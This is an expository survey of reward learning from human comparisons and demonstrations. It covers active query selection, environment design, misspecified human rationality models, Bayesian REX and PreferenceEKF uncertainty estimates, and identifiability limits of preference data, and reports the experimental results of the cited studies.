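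The experiments used four simulated tasks: a simple linear system with six state variables, a car on a highway, a robot that tosses an object into baskets, and a Fetch robot arm that reaches for a goal while avoiding an obstacle. In each task, 100 simulated users with random weights answered questions from a pool of 500,000 random pairs. Choosing questions by information gain led to faster learning than choosing them by volume removal in all four tasks, whether or not users could answer "About Equal".

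It also led to fewer wrong answers, particularly early on, though only slightly fewer than random questions did. Much of the reason its questions were easier, then, is that it avoided the hard ones that volume removal selects. Because the users were simulated, we can't tell from these results whether real people find the questions easier.

### Studies with 15 and 12 people

Two studies addressed this. Fifteen people answered questions about the simulated car and the tossing robot, and 12 answered questions about a physical Fetch arm. For each task, they saw 15 questions from each rule in random order, without knowing which rule had produced each one. Participants could not choose "About Equal", so the evidence for that option comes only from simulation.

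Participants rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). They also reported fewer indistinguishable pairs, and the difference was significant for the car and the tossing robot. At the end, the researchers showed them the best trajectory under the weights from each rule for those two tasks, and participants tended to prefer the one from information gain (p < 0.05).

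The ease ratings are good evidence that the choice model roughly predicts which questions people find hard. The final preferences are weaker evidence about the weights, because each person judged only one pair of trajectories per task. Participants also ranked the features before they started, to encourage consistent answers, so people who hadn't thought about the features beforehand might answer less consistently.

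Information gain became the standard baseline for new methods. Researchers also used it for rewards with many more parameters. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), it was the best of three query rules for neural-network rewards.

### Uncertainty that doesn't affect behaviour

Learning the weights precisely can waste questions. Suppose every hazard entry on the delivery robot's routes saves at least four minutes. The robot then makes the same choices for any penalty between one and three minutes, but information gain still rewards questions that narrow that range.

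*A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) lets the designer define when two rewards are similar enough, for example when they rank a set of trajectories in the same way. The method then picks the question expected to make two rewards drawn from the posterior most similar. If the questions come from a simulator but the robot will work in a real kitchen, the designer can measure similarity on kitchen trajectories. Across a synthetic task, an assistive robot task and a language task, the learned rewards transferred to new settings up to 85 per cent better than those learned with information gain. However, the designer has to know in advance what the reward is for, which information gain about the weights does not require.

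### CRED: designing the place where trajectories differ

A query rule can select only from possible comparisons. For example, it can select the two-minute offer in the table only if the map has a hazardous short cut that saves about two minutes.

*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets the computer redesign the simulated environment as well as choose the trajectories. For a given environment, it samples weight vectors from the posterior and keeps a varied subset. It then plans the best trajectory for each vector and calculates the information gain for every pair of trajectories. In the delivery example, it would plan one route for a one-minute penalty and another for a three-minute penalty. If both routes follow the same streets, that environment can't be used to tell the two penalties apart.

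An outer search then looks for an environment where the best pair is more informative. Testing each environment is slow, so the search uses Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to predict how informative untested environments will be and favours those where the prediction is high or uncertain. The search varied wind strength for a lunar lander, object positions for a robot carrying coffee over a table, and road surfaces for a delivery robot.

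Ten simulated users with different weights answered the questions. Accuracy was the correlation between true and estimated rewards over a grid of feature values. One baseline applied information gain to random trajectories in a fixed environment. Another, modelled on the method of Christiano and colleagues, planned with the average weights and added random exploration.

CRED had the highest final accuracy in all three tasks, with correlations of 0.998 for the lander, 0.979 for the table and 0.906 for navigation. It passed 0.95 within 4 questions for the lander and 10 for the table, and approached its final value for navigation after about 16. The average-weights baseline levelled off at about 0.60. Removing either the environment search or the planning based on sampled weights made learning slower or less accurate.

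The gain over simpler ways of varying the environment was less consistent. In navigation, random trajectories in randomly chosen environments were competitive with CRED. These trajectories didn't have to reach the goal, so they covered a wider range of feature values. Tung and colleagues suspected that people would find such routes hard to compare, and tested this with 25 participants who answered 6 questions per task for each method.

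| Method | Median correlation, table | Median correlation, navigation | Median ease of choosing (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRED | 0.97 | 0.78 | 6.0 |
| Random trajectories in random environments | 0.75 | 0.57 | 4.5 |
| Average weights with exploration | 0.51 | 0.38 | 5.0 |

After correction for multiple comparisons, CRED was significantly more accurate than both alternatives in the navigation task. In the tabletop task, it was significantly more accurate than only the average-weights method. Participants also reported less mental workload with CRED.

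The correlations measure how well people conveyed priorities that the researchers had given them, such as keeping coffee away from electronics. The "true" weights are exact numbers assigned to these priorities, for example −2 for electronics and −0.1 for fruit. A participant could follow the instructions sensibly and still have different numbers in mind, so a correlation below 1 doesn't necessarily mean that the method inferred the participant's weights incorrectly.

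### Asking about what the teaching missed

Starting from demonstrations can reduce the number of questions needed. In simulations by Palan and colleagues, one demonstration and 10 questions achieved the same alignment as 20 to 35 questions alone, depending on the task. But for the Fetch arm, which is hard to demonstrate with, three demonstrations gave worse results than one. Poor demonstrations concentrate the distribution over reward weights in the wrong place, and the first questions are then needed to correct it.

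In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) tackle this problem feature by feature. Someone showing a robot how to carry coffee might keep it well away from a laptop but pay little attention to the people nearby. Their method uses the variation in the demonstrations to identify which features the teacher neglected. It also asks a language model ten times whether each feature matters for the task, and treats a feature as irrelevant if most answers are no.

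The algorithm then edits the distribution over weights that it learned from the demonstrations. It keeps the estimates for well-taught features, discards those for neglected features and pulls the weights of irrelevant features towards zero. It can still use information gain, unchanged, to choose questions. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about the neglected features, so the most informative questions are about those.

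The second part of the method directs the person's attention. One of the participants in Palan and colleagues' study had found it tricky to work out what a question was about, and wanted the system to explain it. Here the robot names the neglected feature and asks the person to focus on it. The choice model gives each feature l its own attention level βₗ:

P(A over B) = 1 / [1 + exp(−Σ βₗ wₗ (Φₗ(A) − Φₗ(B)))]

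With no explanation, every feature has the same positive β. With an explanation, β is zero for all features except those the robot named, so the other features have no effect on the modeled answer.

In simulation, a robot arm carried either a utensil past a stove or a cup of coffee past a laptop. Each scene had four features that mattered and four that didn't, and learning began with 10 demonstrations that neglected one or two of the relevant features. The main baseline combined the unedited demonstrations with information gain. Merker and colleagues scored each method by the true reward of the 20 test trajectories it ranked highest.

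The edited distribution improved this score by 13.0 per cent after 5 questions and 11.3 per cent after 10, averaged over 20 combinations of scene and neglected features. The largest gain was 30.8 per cent, after 4 questions. A version that edited only the irrelevant features also beat the baseline, but by less, so a large part of the benefit came from discarding misleading evidence about features that did matter.

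Explanations helped early, but with one neglected feature, the score peaked after a few questions and then declined. Answers about distance to a person, for example, don't show how that distance trades off against distance to the laptop. The model also limits the length of the weight vector, so as the weight on the neglected feature grew, the others had to shrink.

### Twelve people with and without explanations

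The user study results were more favourable. Twelve participants answered 10 questions per task, with and without the edited distribution and with and without explanations. Each change improved the learned reward by a similar amount, and using both worked best. Explanations also made the questions easier and reduced the reported workload from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale.

This differs from the simulations, where adding explanations to the baseline eventually made it worse. The simulated users attended equally to every feature unless the robot told them otherwise. Real people probably didn't, so they benefited more from being told which features to focus on. The study also stopped at 10 questions, possibly before the drawbacks became visible.

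Other conditions were also favourable. The researchers told participants the goals, used simulated demonstrations that ignored exactly one feature, and gave the algorithm the correct list of neglected features. In simulations where the algorithm had to work out the list itself, it sometimes discarded good evidence that the demonstrations had provided about a feature.

Participants did not significantly prefer the versions with explanations. One wasn't sure how much priority to give the named feature over the others, and another liked balancing the features. Both comments are a problem for the attention model, in which people ignore every feature the robot doesn't name. If people balance the features anyway, the algorithm attributes their whole answer to the named one.

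### When the model of the person is wrong

All these methods use a model of the person both to choose each question and to interpret the answer. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that this model's accuracy limits their approach.

If β is inflated, errors from the two uses can combine. Suppose two routes differ in reward by only 0.1, with one better if the hazard penalty is one minute and the other better if it is three. With the true β of 2.94, people pick the better route 57 per cent of the time and the question yields about 0.015 bits. If the robot assumes a β ten times too high, it predicts that people will pick the better route 95 per cent of the time and that the question will yield 0.71 bits. It may therefore ask the question even though the answer is nearly a coin toss. It then assigns 95 per cent probability to whichever hypothesis the answer favours, and is wrong 43 per cent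 of the time.

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found in simulated grid worlds that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. This is because a high β makes mistakes very improbable under the model. If someone picks the worse of two trajectories whose rewards differ by 1, that answer has a probability of 27 per cent under the true weights when β is 1, but only about 1 in 22,000 when β is 10, so a single mistake can nearly rule out the true weights. If the person makes no mistakes, a low β merely makes the robot less confident than it could be.

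Assuming too low a β can still lead the robot to ask poor questions when it can choose between kinds of feedback. In one simulation, comparisons were very reliable (β = 10) and demonstrations very unreliable (β = 0.1), but the algorithm assumed a β of 1 for both. Correcting the values used to choose questions made a large difference, because the algorithm had undervalued comparisons.

Ghosal and colleagues recommend estimating β from answers to practice questions in which the person pursues a known reward. In their study of seven people, this improved learning from demonstrations, which they had made difficult by adding slippery controls. It made little difference for comparisons, because participants answered those almost perfectly. That is reassuring for simple comparisons in a grid world, but we can't tell from seven people how reliable answers are in harder tasks.

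A well-chosen β can't correct every systematic bias. Fitting β reduced errors when simulated people giving demonstrations focused too much on immediate rewards, but not when they were too optimistic about what would happen. *Human irrationality* (2021) found that the kind of irrationality had some effect on reward inference even when the algorithm modeled it correctly, but that wrongly assuming ordinary random errors did far more damage.

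*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that an arbitrarily small error in the model of the person can, in the worst case, produce a very large error in the inferred reward. The proof relies on changing the person's behaviour at exactly the actions in the data, which is unlikely to happen by chance. But if the probability of each action is a strongly log-concave function of the reward parameters, meaning that its logarithm always curves downwards by at least a fixed amount, the expected squared error in those parameters grows at most in proportion to the error in the model.

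These results concern demonstrations, and the reassuring one doesn't carry over directly to comparisons. If two trajectories agree on a feature, a Bradley–Terry answer comparing them has no such curvature in that feature's direction. A set of comparisons can provide this curvature only if the pairs differ in enough ways, and a handful of pairs may not.

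## From 2020: sampling many reward hypotheses quickly

Choosing questions by information gain requires many samples from the posterior, and so does estimating how wrong a learned reward might be. Drawing a sample takes little compute when the data are comparisons and the reward has a few named features, but it could take hours when the data were demonstrations and the features had to come from screen images.

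### A planning problem for every sample

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, computes a posterior over rewards from demonstrations. It usually assumes that the demonstrator tends to choose actions with good long-term consequences:

P(action a in state s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, b))

The sum covers every action b available in state s. Q(s, a) is the total reward, with later rewards discounted, from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. To calculate it, the computer has to solve a planning problem to find the optimal behavior under the proposed reward. MCMC may propose thousands of rewards, and the computer has to solve a new planning problem for each one.

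In small problems this is manageable. Successive proposals are similar, so the computer can start from the previous policy and improve it in a few steps, as *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains. But in an Atari game, solving one planning problem means training an agent from scratch. Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences*, put the time at more than 10 hours per sample. At that rate, a chain of 100,000 samples would take over a century.

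Comparisons avoid the planning step, because the Bradley–Terry formula needs only the proposed rewards of the two trajectories. Evaluating it doesn't require finding the best behaviour or simulating anything. But a comparison covers only the two trajectories shown, whereas a good demonstration implies that the chosen actions were better than all the alternatives.

Brown and colleagues measured this trade-off in 100 random grid worlds with 36 squares and four features, which are small enough for both kinds of inference. The table gives the average loss from planning with the posterior mean instead of the true reward.

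| Data | 2 trajectories | 5 | 10 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal demonstrations | 0.044 | 0.033 | 0.020 | 0.006 |
| Random behaviour, correctly ranked | 1.779 | 0.421 | 0.019 | 0.006 |

Two ranked trajectories provide only one comparison, but ten provide 45, and at that point ranked random trajectories were as useful as perfect demonstrations. Rankings need trajectories of varied quality, however. When every comparison was between an optimal demonstration and a random trajectory, the loss levelled off at 0.034. The standard method had a loss of about 3 when it was given random trajectories as if they were good demonstrations, no matter how many it received.

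There is now also a way to learn from demonstrations without planning at every step. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sample the Q-values instead of the rewards. Working out the reward from the Q-values is easy:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × (expected Q-value of the best action in the next state)

where γ is the discount factor. The calculation also provides the slope of the posterior, so they can use Hybrid Monte Carlo, as Wilson and colleagues did for policies.

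### T-REX: one reward from a ranking

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) introduced Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation (T-REX) in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* to outperform the demonstrator. It applied the comparison likelihood to video games and simulated robots. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward that makes the demonstrations look nearly optimal, so an agent trained on that reward tends to reproduce their faults. T-REX searches for a reward that explains why some demonstrations rank above others. If the higher-ranked ones get further along a track, a reward for progress explains the ranking, and an agent that maximises it may get further than any of them.

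T-REX trains a neural-network reward as Christiano and colleagues did, but on ranked demonstrations. A few demonstrations provide few pairs, so T-REX also compares short snippets. For simulated walking robots, Brown and colleagues made 5,000 pairs of 50-step snippets from as few as nine demonstrations. Each snippet inherits the rank of its demonstration. Some labels are wrong because a poor demonstration can contain good moments.

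T-REX finishes learning the reward before doing any planning, then runs reinforcement learning once. The resulting agents often scored more than twice as high as the best demonstration. Unlike the method of Christiano and colleagues, T-REX doesn't need a person to keep answering questions while the agent trains. But it produces only one reward and doesn't identify other rewards that would explain the ranking equally well.

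### Bayesian REX: freezing all but the last layer

Bayesian REX, which Brown and Niekum presented at a workshop in 2019 and Brown and colleagues extended in 2020, samples from the posterior instead. Sampling every parameter of a large network would be too slow, so the method splits the network into early layers that produce features and a last layer that holds the reward weights.

It trains the features first. For Atari, the network compresses four consecutive screen images into 64 numbers and is trained to make those numbers useful for five tasks: identifying the player's action, predicting what happens next, estimating the time between two moments, reconstructing the images, and telling which of two demonstrations ranks higher. Only the last task uses the ranking. The others help the network encode things such as the player's movement and progress, which it might not learn from a short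 ranking alone.

The method then freezes everything except the network's last layer. A trajectory's reward is w·Φ, as in the driving studies, but Φ now holds the totals of 64 learned features. The method calculates Φ once for each demonstration and stores it. Each MCMC step adds a little random noise to w, rescales it to length 1, and accepts or rejects the result using the Bradley–Terry likelihood with β = 1.

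Let m be the number of demonstrations, T their length, N the number of samples, k the number of features and C the cost of one pass through the network. The total cost is roughly

m × T × N × C if every parameter can change

m × T × C + m × k × N if only the last layer can change

For 12 demonstrations of 1,000 frames each and 100,000 samples, the first formula gives 1.2 billion passes through the network, while the second gives 12,000 passes and about 77 million multiplications. Drawing 100,000 samples with 66 preference labels took about 5 minutes on a laptop. That time excludes training the features, which used a powerful graphics processor but had to be done only once.

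The 66 labels cover every pair of the 12 ranked demonstrations. There are about 479 million ways to rank 12 items, so a complete ranking contains at most 29 bits of information, but the likelihood treats the 66 pairs as separate observations. If they all come from a single ranking, the posterior will probably be too confident. The same ranking also helps to train the features, and the posterior doesn't account for uncertainty in those features. The 100,000 samples also provide far less information than 100,000 independent samples would, because each differs only slightly from the one before.

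### Five Atari games from 12 demonstrations

For the main experiment, Brown and colleagues took 12 demonstrations per game from partly trained agents and ranked them by game score. They hid the score and the number of lives from the learner. They then trained a new agent on the posterior mean reward and averaged its true score over 30 episodes.

| Game | Best demonstration | Bayesian REX | T-REX |
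|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 5,505 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 32 | 391 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 488 | 587 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 735 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,119 | 1,033 |

Bayesian REX scored higher than the best demonstration in all five games and higher than T-REX in three, although the difference in Space Invaders is only about one standard error. GAIL, which imitates demonstrations, never matched the best one. The MAP estimate scored about the same as the posterior mean in some games but much lower in Enduro.

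The ranking was needed to learn both the features and the weights. When the researchers trained the features without it, the agents scored nothing in Enduro and less than 200 in Beam Rider. The ranking had no errors because it came from the game itself. The experiment shows that rankings can contain enough information to learn these games, but not how well the method works when a person makes mistakes in the ranking.

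### A lower bound on a policy's value

The main advantage over T-REX is that the samples can show how uncertain a policy's value is. Because the reward is linear, a policy's value is w·Φ, where Φ now stands for the policy's average feature totals. Brown and colleagues estimated these totals from 100 games and multiplied them by every sampled w. The 5th percentile of the results is a lower bound. If the posterior is right, the policy's true value has a 95 per cent chance of being at least this high.

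The Beam Rider experiment tested four partly trained policies and one that never acts. The predicted values are on the scale of the learned reward, not the game score.

| Beam Rider policy | Predicted mean | 5th percentile | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17.1 | 7.9 | 481 |
| B | 22.7 | 11.9 | 703 |
| C | 45.5 | 24.9 | 1,829 |
| D | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 |
| Does nothing | 102.5 | −1557.1 | 0 |

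Both predictions put A to D in the right order. But the mean is higher for a policy that does nothing than for any of these four. Better players last longer, so a reward function that gives a little reward for every step can explain the ranking about as well as one that rewards shooting enemies. The inactive policy survives until the emulator stops the game after 99,994 steps, and it collects the small reward at every step.

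The lower bound reveals the problem because the inactive policy's reward per step varies across the samples. The mean is about 0.001, but the 5th percentile is −0.016. Over 100,000 steps, this small difference adds up to a very wide range of predicted values.

### Two more demonstrations for Breakout

A low bound doesn't always mean a bad policy, as the results for Breakout show. In this game, the player bounces a ball to knock out layers of bricks. The inactive policy never releases the ball. Another policy, trained on the MAP reward, plays very well.

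| Breakout policy | True score | Mean before | 5th percentile before | Mean after | 5th percentile after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 41 | 13.9 | 6.2 | 26.3 | 17.1 |
| Trained on the MAP reward | 401 | 98.2 | −370.2 | 606.8 | 289.1 |
| Does nothing | 0 | 41.2 | 1.0 | −5.0 | −13.5 |

Before the correction, the bound made the best policy look far riskier than doing nothing. Brown and colleagues suggest that because the best demonstration had scored only 32, the demonstrations did not show whether hitting the upper layers was good or bad. Someone choosing by the lower bound would have rejected the policy for going beyond the demonstrations, even though the method was meant to do that.

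The researchers then added one game from each of these two policies, ranking the MAP policy's game above the original 12 demonstrations and the inactive policy's game below them. After they ran MCMC again, the mean and the bound both ranked the policies correctly. The two added games supply up to 25 new pairwise preferences. They were also well chosen, since they came from the two policies that the posterior had misjudged.

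In Seaquest, the lower bound did not reveal that the samples overrated the inactive policy. That policy had a predicted mean of 2,471.6 and a lower bound of 842.5, while no partly trained policy had a bound above 25.4. Nearly all the samples shared this error, so disagreement among them could not expose it. Adding one ranked segment of inactive play lowered the bound to −578.2, but someone first had to suspect that inactivity was a problem.

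For comparison, the researchers tested an ensemble of five T-REX networks. It did predict a low value for inactivity in Seaquest, but it ranked policy A above the three better policies in both Seaquest and Breakout. Brown and colleagues state that their bounds are safe only if the features are good, the preferences are accurate and the MCMC walk explores the posterior quickly enough.

### Adding a feature that the designer missed

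If the frozen features omit something that matters, no choice of weights can add it. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* therefore learns a feature from the person's answers. It keeps four hand-written driving features and adds a fifth, which a small neural network calculates from the car's lateral position, heading, speed and distance to the other car. The weights on the hand-written features remain readable.

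Fifteen licensed drivers answered 100 questions each. For each question, the computer picked two plausible but different weight vectors and showed the best drive under each. The researchers preferred this to choosing questions by information gain, which could produce unrealistic choices. In one example, the user had to choose between a car that repeatedly hit another car and one that left the road and reversed.

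The network has about 600 parameters and learned from only 70 of each driver's answers, so overfitting was a serious risk. To limit it, the researchers trained the network 40 times from different random starts and kept the five versions that best predicted the other 30 answers. They then tested these on 75 new questions.

The extra feature improved accuracy for 14 of the 15 drivers, by 2 to 21 per cent. The exception was the driver whose answers the original features already predicted best. A second learned feature was largely redundant.

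The new feature was partly interpretable. For one driver, it was highest when the car drove straight ahead, just to the left of the other car, and it fell when the two cars came close. It couldn't distinguish being in front from being behind, because the network received only the distance between the cars. When the researchers added an input that showed whether the cars were moving apart, the feature was higher when the car was in front.

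With the hand-written features alone, the best drive was almost the same for nearly everyone, as in Sadigh's study. The learned feature produced more varied drives. The drivers did not rate these drives, so it's unclear whether they would have preferred them. The final training step also replaces the posterior over weights with single estimates, so this more flexible method no longer shows how uncertain the reward is.

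A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over whole reward functions, so it still represents uncertainty about the reward but doesn't assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features. It does assume that trajectories with similar features tend to have similar rewards. The flexible model that beat the linear reward at mini-golf in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* was a Gaussian process. It predicted 74 per cent of users' test answers, compared with 62 per cent for the linear reward. The study had only ten users, with five test questions each, but they also rated the robot's final shot much higher with the Gaussian process, at 6.9 out of 9 compared with 3.4. The calculations become slow with many features, so a designer still has to find a few good ones.

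### PreferenceEKF: updating a network after each answer

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, published in September 2026, describes PreferenceEKF, a method that lets all layers of a network change while keeping a distribution over its parameters. It uses an extended Kalman filter, which engineers use to track moving objects from noisy measurements. The filter keeps a normal distribution over the unknown quantities and adjusts it after each measurement. Here the unknowns are the network's parameters, and each answer from the person is a measurement.

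A normal distribution needs a covariance for every pair of parameters. The networks in the main experiments had more than 4,000 parameters, which would mean over 16 million entries. PreferenceEKF therefore allows the parameters θ to vary only in 200 directions:

θ = θ* + Az

The starting point θ* and the matrix of directions A stay fixed, and the filter estimates the 200 numbers in z. In the main experiments, the procedure was as follows:

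1. Train the whole network on 8 answered comparisons, saving 200 snapshots of its parameters along the way.
2. Use the final snapshot as θ*, and the main directions in which the snapshots differ as the columns of A.
3. Start with a normal distribution for z, centred on zero.
4. Draw 100 samples of z, turn each into a network, and use them to find the comparison with the highest information gain.
5. Update the distribution with the answer, then return to step 4 until the person has answered 60 questions.

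For the update, let p be the predicted probability that the person prefers A, and let y be 1 if they choose A and 0 if they choose B. H is the slope of p with respect to z, μ and Σ are the current mean and covariance of z, and V is the assumed noise. In simplified form, the update is

K = ΣHᵀ / (HΣHᵀ + V)

new μ = μ + K(y − p)

new Σ = Σ − KHΣ

The mean moves by the gain K times the prediction error, y − p. K depends on the slope H, which is proportional to p(1 − p). The slope is largest when the filter assigns both answers equal probability and almost zero when it assigns one a probability close to 1.

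This makes the filter slow to correct its own confident mistakes, although it also limits the effect of a surprising answer that the person gave by accident. Take a single unknown z with variance 0.07, noise V of 0.07, and a reward difference of 2z. If the filter gives both answers equal probability, an answer of A moves the mean by 0.2. If it gives A a probability of 98 per cent and the person chooses B, the mean moves by only 0.04. Under the exact Bradley–Terry likelihood, the most probable value of z would move by about 0.07 in the first case and 0.14 in the second.

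### Speed and accuracy on 12 simulated tasks

The experiments used 12 simulated tasks, including walking robots, a robot hand and mazes. A program answered the comparison questions according to the true reward, but roughly 5 to 15 per cent of its answers were wrong. The researchers scored each method by the probability it assigned to the answers on new comparisons.

PreferenceEKF took 12.1 minutes. A method that used MCMC for the last layer only, as Bayesian REX does, took 780.2 minutes and was about as accurate. Much of the difference arises because PreferenceEKF updates using only the latest answer, while the MCMC method ran a new chain on all the data after each answer. Bayesian REX needed only minutes because it ran MCMC once, on a finished set of rankings. PreferenceEKF therefore helps most when the computer has to choose each question based on the previous answers.

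It was significantly more accurate than an ensemble of five networks and two other approximations. But choosing its questions by information gain did not significantly improve on asking at random (p = 0.077), although it clearly helped the ensemble and the MCMC method. Better predictions didn't lead to better behaviour. Policies trained on rewards from each of the five methods performed about equally well, either matching policies trained on the true reward or doing slightly worse.

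PreferenceEKF also rules out some rewards before the first question, much as frozen features do, because it can only reach networks along its 200 directions. In the main version, those directions come from training on 8 answers. Random directions worked about as well or better when there were enough of them. The results were sensitive to the assumed noise. When it was set too low and the starting distribution was wide, accuracy improved for a few questions and then steadily declined.

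None of the five methods predicted preferences well from crowd workers' real answers. The researchers attribute this to differences between the workers, which a normal distribution can't represent because it has a single peak. But a more flexible distribution might not fix this, since all five methods assume that all the answers reflect the same reward.

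## From 2022: what comparisons cannot determine

More answers reduce only some of the uncertainty about a person's reward. The reward is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it, or the part of it that matters. A lack of identifiability limits every method, because a better sampler or a larger network can't extract information that the answers don't contain.

### A feature that never varies

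Suppose every route in the delivery example also crosses one school street, and we add this as a third feature:

A = (2, 1, 1)  B = (1, 0, 1)  D = (4, 1, 1)

The feature differences in the two comparisons are now

B − A = (−1, −1, 0)  D − B = (3, 1, 0)

The third entry is zero both times, so w₃ drops out of the Bradley–Terry formula. Someone who hates the robot crossing school streets would give the same answers as someone who doesn't care. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the posterior for w₃ equals its prior no matter how many of these answers are collected. Constraining the weights to unit length can make w₃ appear close to zero even though no comparison tested it, because with a fixed β, a long series of consistent answers favours vectors with most of their length in the first two weights.

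None of this matters if every future route also crosses one school street. But if a new route avoids the school, the planner's choice depends on w₃, and therefore on the prior.

Two features that always change together cause a similar problem. If every hazard entry also sets off an alarm, comparisons can determine the combined penalty but not how much of it is due to the alarm. In general, comparisons constrain the weights only along the directions in which the compared trajectories differ. If we write these differences as the rows of a matrix, its rank is the number of independent directions. With p features, comparisons can determine all the weights only if the rank is p.

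*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) states this condition in terms of trajectories. In the best case, p + 1 trajectories are enough, provided that the matrix of their feature totals, with an extra column of ones, has rank p + 1. The matrix for the three delivery routes has the required rank with the original two features, but not with school streets included. More routes of the same kind would not help, because the school column duplicates the column of ones.

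The result also requires graded answers that reveal the exact choice probability for each pair. If the log-odds are exactly 1 in both delivery comparisons, then −w₁ − w₂ = 1 and 3w₁ + w₂ = 1, so the weights must be (1, −2). A single answer to each question gives only two inequalities, which leave a range of possible weights. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues expect to need many more than p + 1 comparisons in practice, partly because nobody knows in advance whether the reward is linear in the listed features.

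When items share no features, only comparisons can link them, as *ResponseRank* (2025) points out. If people compare poems only with poems and programs only with programs, their answers don't show how a poem's reward compares with a program's.

### When the remaining ambiguity is harmless

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, studied reward functions that can assign any value to each transition from one state to another. They define a reward transformation as a rule that turns one reward function into another, and a data source's invariances as the transformations that leave its data unchanged. In the delivery example, changing w₃ is an invariance.

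A less obvious one is potential shaping. Give every state s a number Φ(s), and replace the reward R(s, a, s′) for moving from s to s′ by action a with

R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

With no discounting (γ = 1), this is like giving the robot 5 points whenever it enters the depot and taking them back whenever it leaves. Over a complete trajectory, the additions cancel except for −Φ at the starting state. If Φ is the same at every starting state, all totals change by the same amount, so the comparisons stay the same.

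| Unlimited data of this kind | Changes to the reward that leave the data unchanged |
|---|---|
| Comparisons of trajectory fragments of any length, with Bradley–Terry errors | Changes to the reward of impossible transitions |
| Comparisons of complete trajectories, with Bradley–Terry errors | Potential shaping with equal Φ at all starting states; changes to transitions the machine can't reach |
| Error-free comparisons of fragments | Multiplication by a positive number; changes to impossible transitions; in some environments, any change that preserves the order of the rewards and keeps zero at zero |

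Error-free answers contain less information than answers with some errors, because they show only which trajectory is better, whereas the error rate also shows by how much. This advantage depends on the errors following the assumed formula exactly. It also depends on the person answering each question often enough to reveal the error rate, so ten answers to ten different questions are not enough.

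Ambiguity is harmless if all the remaining rewards lead to the same result in the intended use. Potential shaping never changes which policies are optimal, so the information in the second row of the table is enough to find an optimal policy in the same environment. Error-free comparisons may not be enough if the outcomes of actions depend on chance.

A new environment can also make harmless ambiguity harmful. If a locked gate blocks a bridge during training, comparisons provide no information about the reward for crossing it, so the learned reward for crossing could have any value when the gate opens. The problem is more serious for demonstrations because, under the usual models, they reveal at most an action's average reward over its possible outcomes. If the probabilities of those outcomes change, the learned reward may be useless for evaluating that action.

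### Three gaps in summed rewards

In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) proved that if people judge short trajectories, called segments, by their summed reward, then comparisons between segments of equal length can fail to reveal the optimal policies in three situations.

Comparisons can fail to determine the best action when people never make mistakes. Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 0, while a risky one gives either r or −10 with equal probability. Someone who compares the outcomes by their rewards ranks r first, 0 second and −10 last, whether r is 9 or 11. But the risky action's average reward is −0.5 if r is 9 and +0.5 if r is 11, so the safe action is better in the first case and the risky one in the second.

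The errors predicted by the Bradley–Terry model would eventually reveal r, but only after a very large number of comparisons. With β = 1, the person would wrongly choose the safe outcome over the win about once in 8,100 comparisons if r is 9, and about once in 60,000 if r is 11. The two cases look identical in a study with a few dozen answers.

The problem can arise even without chance events. Suppose a robot can quit for a penalty of 10 or finish a task in two steps. Whether the penalty per step is 4 or 6, people who compare single steps will prefer each step to quitting. But finishing is better than quitting only if the penalty per step is 4, since the two steps then total 8 rather than 12.

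The next gap appears when a task can take different numbers of steps. Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches its goal. Adding 2 points to every step turns the penalty into a reward, so the best policy is now to avoid the goal forever. But both segments in a comparison have the same length, so both totals rise by the same amount and the answers don't change. The number of steps is a constant feature, like the school street. Skalse and colleagues reach a more favourable result for fragments because they allow the lengths to differ, which reveals the added constant.

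Knox and colleagues found that, because of this ambiguity, learning from summed rewards performed extremely poorly without a special correction in grid worlds that end at a goal. They suggest that the ambiguity may also partly explain why researchers so often force every task to last a fixed number of steps.

Finally, comparisons between one-step segments cannot determine the discount factor γ, because discounting has no effect on the total of a single step. Yet γ can change which policy is best. A reward of 10 after five steps is worth 7.7 now if γ is 0.95 and 4.4 if γ is 0.85, so an agent offered a reward of 6 immediately should wait in the first case but not in the second. Most work on language models treats a whole response as a single step, so someone has to choose γ separately.

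### Preferences based on regret

Knox and colleagues proposed that people judge a segment by how good its decisions are, not just by the rewards it contains. For example, one clip might show a car speeding towards a wall but end before the crash, while another shows the car escaping a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher summed reward because only the second contains a penalty, but most people would probably prefer the second.

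Their measure is regret, the reward lost by not acting optimally. If actions have predictable results, a segment's regret is

V(start) − [summed reward + V(end)]

where V is the total future reward from acting optimally. When chance is involved, they replace the actual outcome of each action with its expected value, so a bad gamble that happens to pay off still has regret. The difference in regret then replaces the difference in summed reward in the logistic formula.

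Segments with zero regret contain only optimal actions, and every other segment has positive regret. Unlimited comparisons therefore reveal which actions are optimal, with or without errors in the answers. This closes all three gaps, but only for people who choose by regret.

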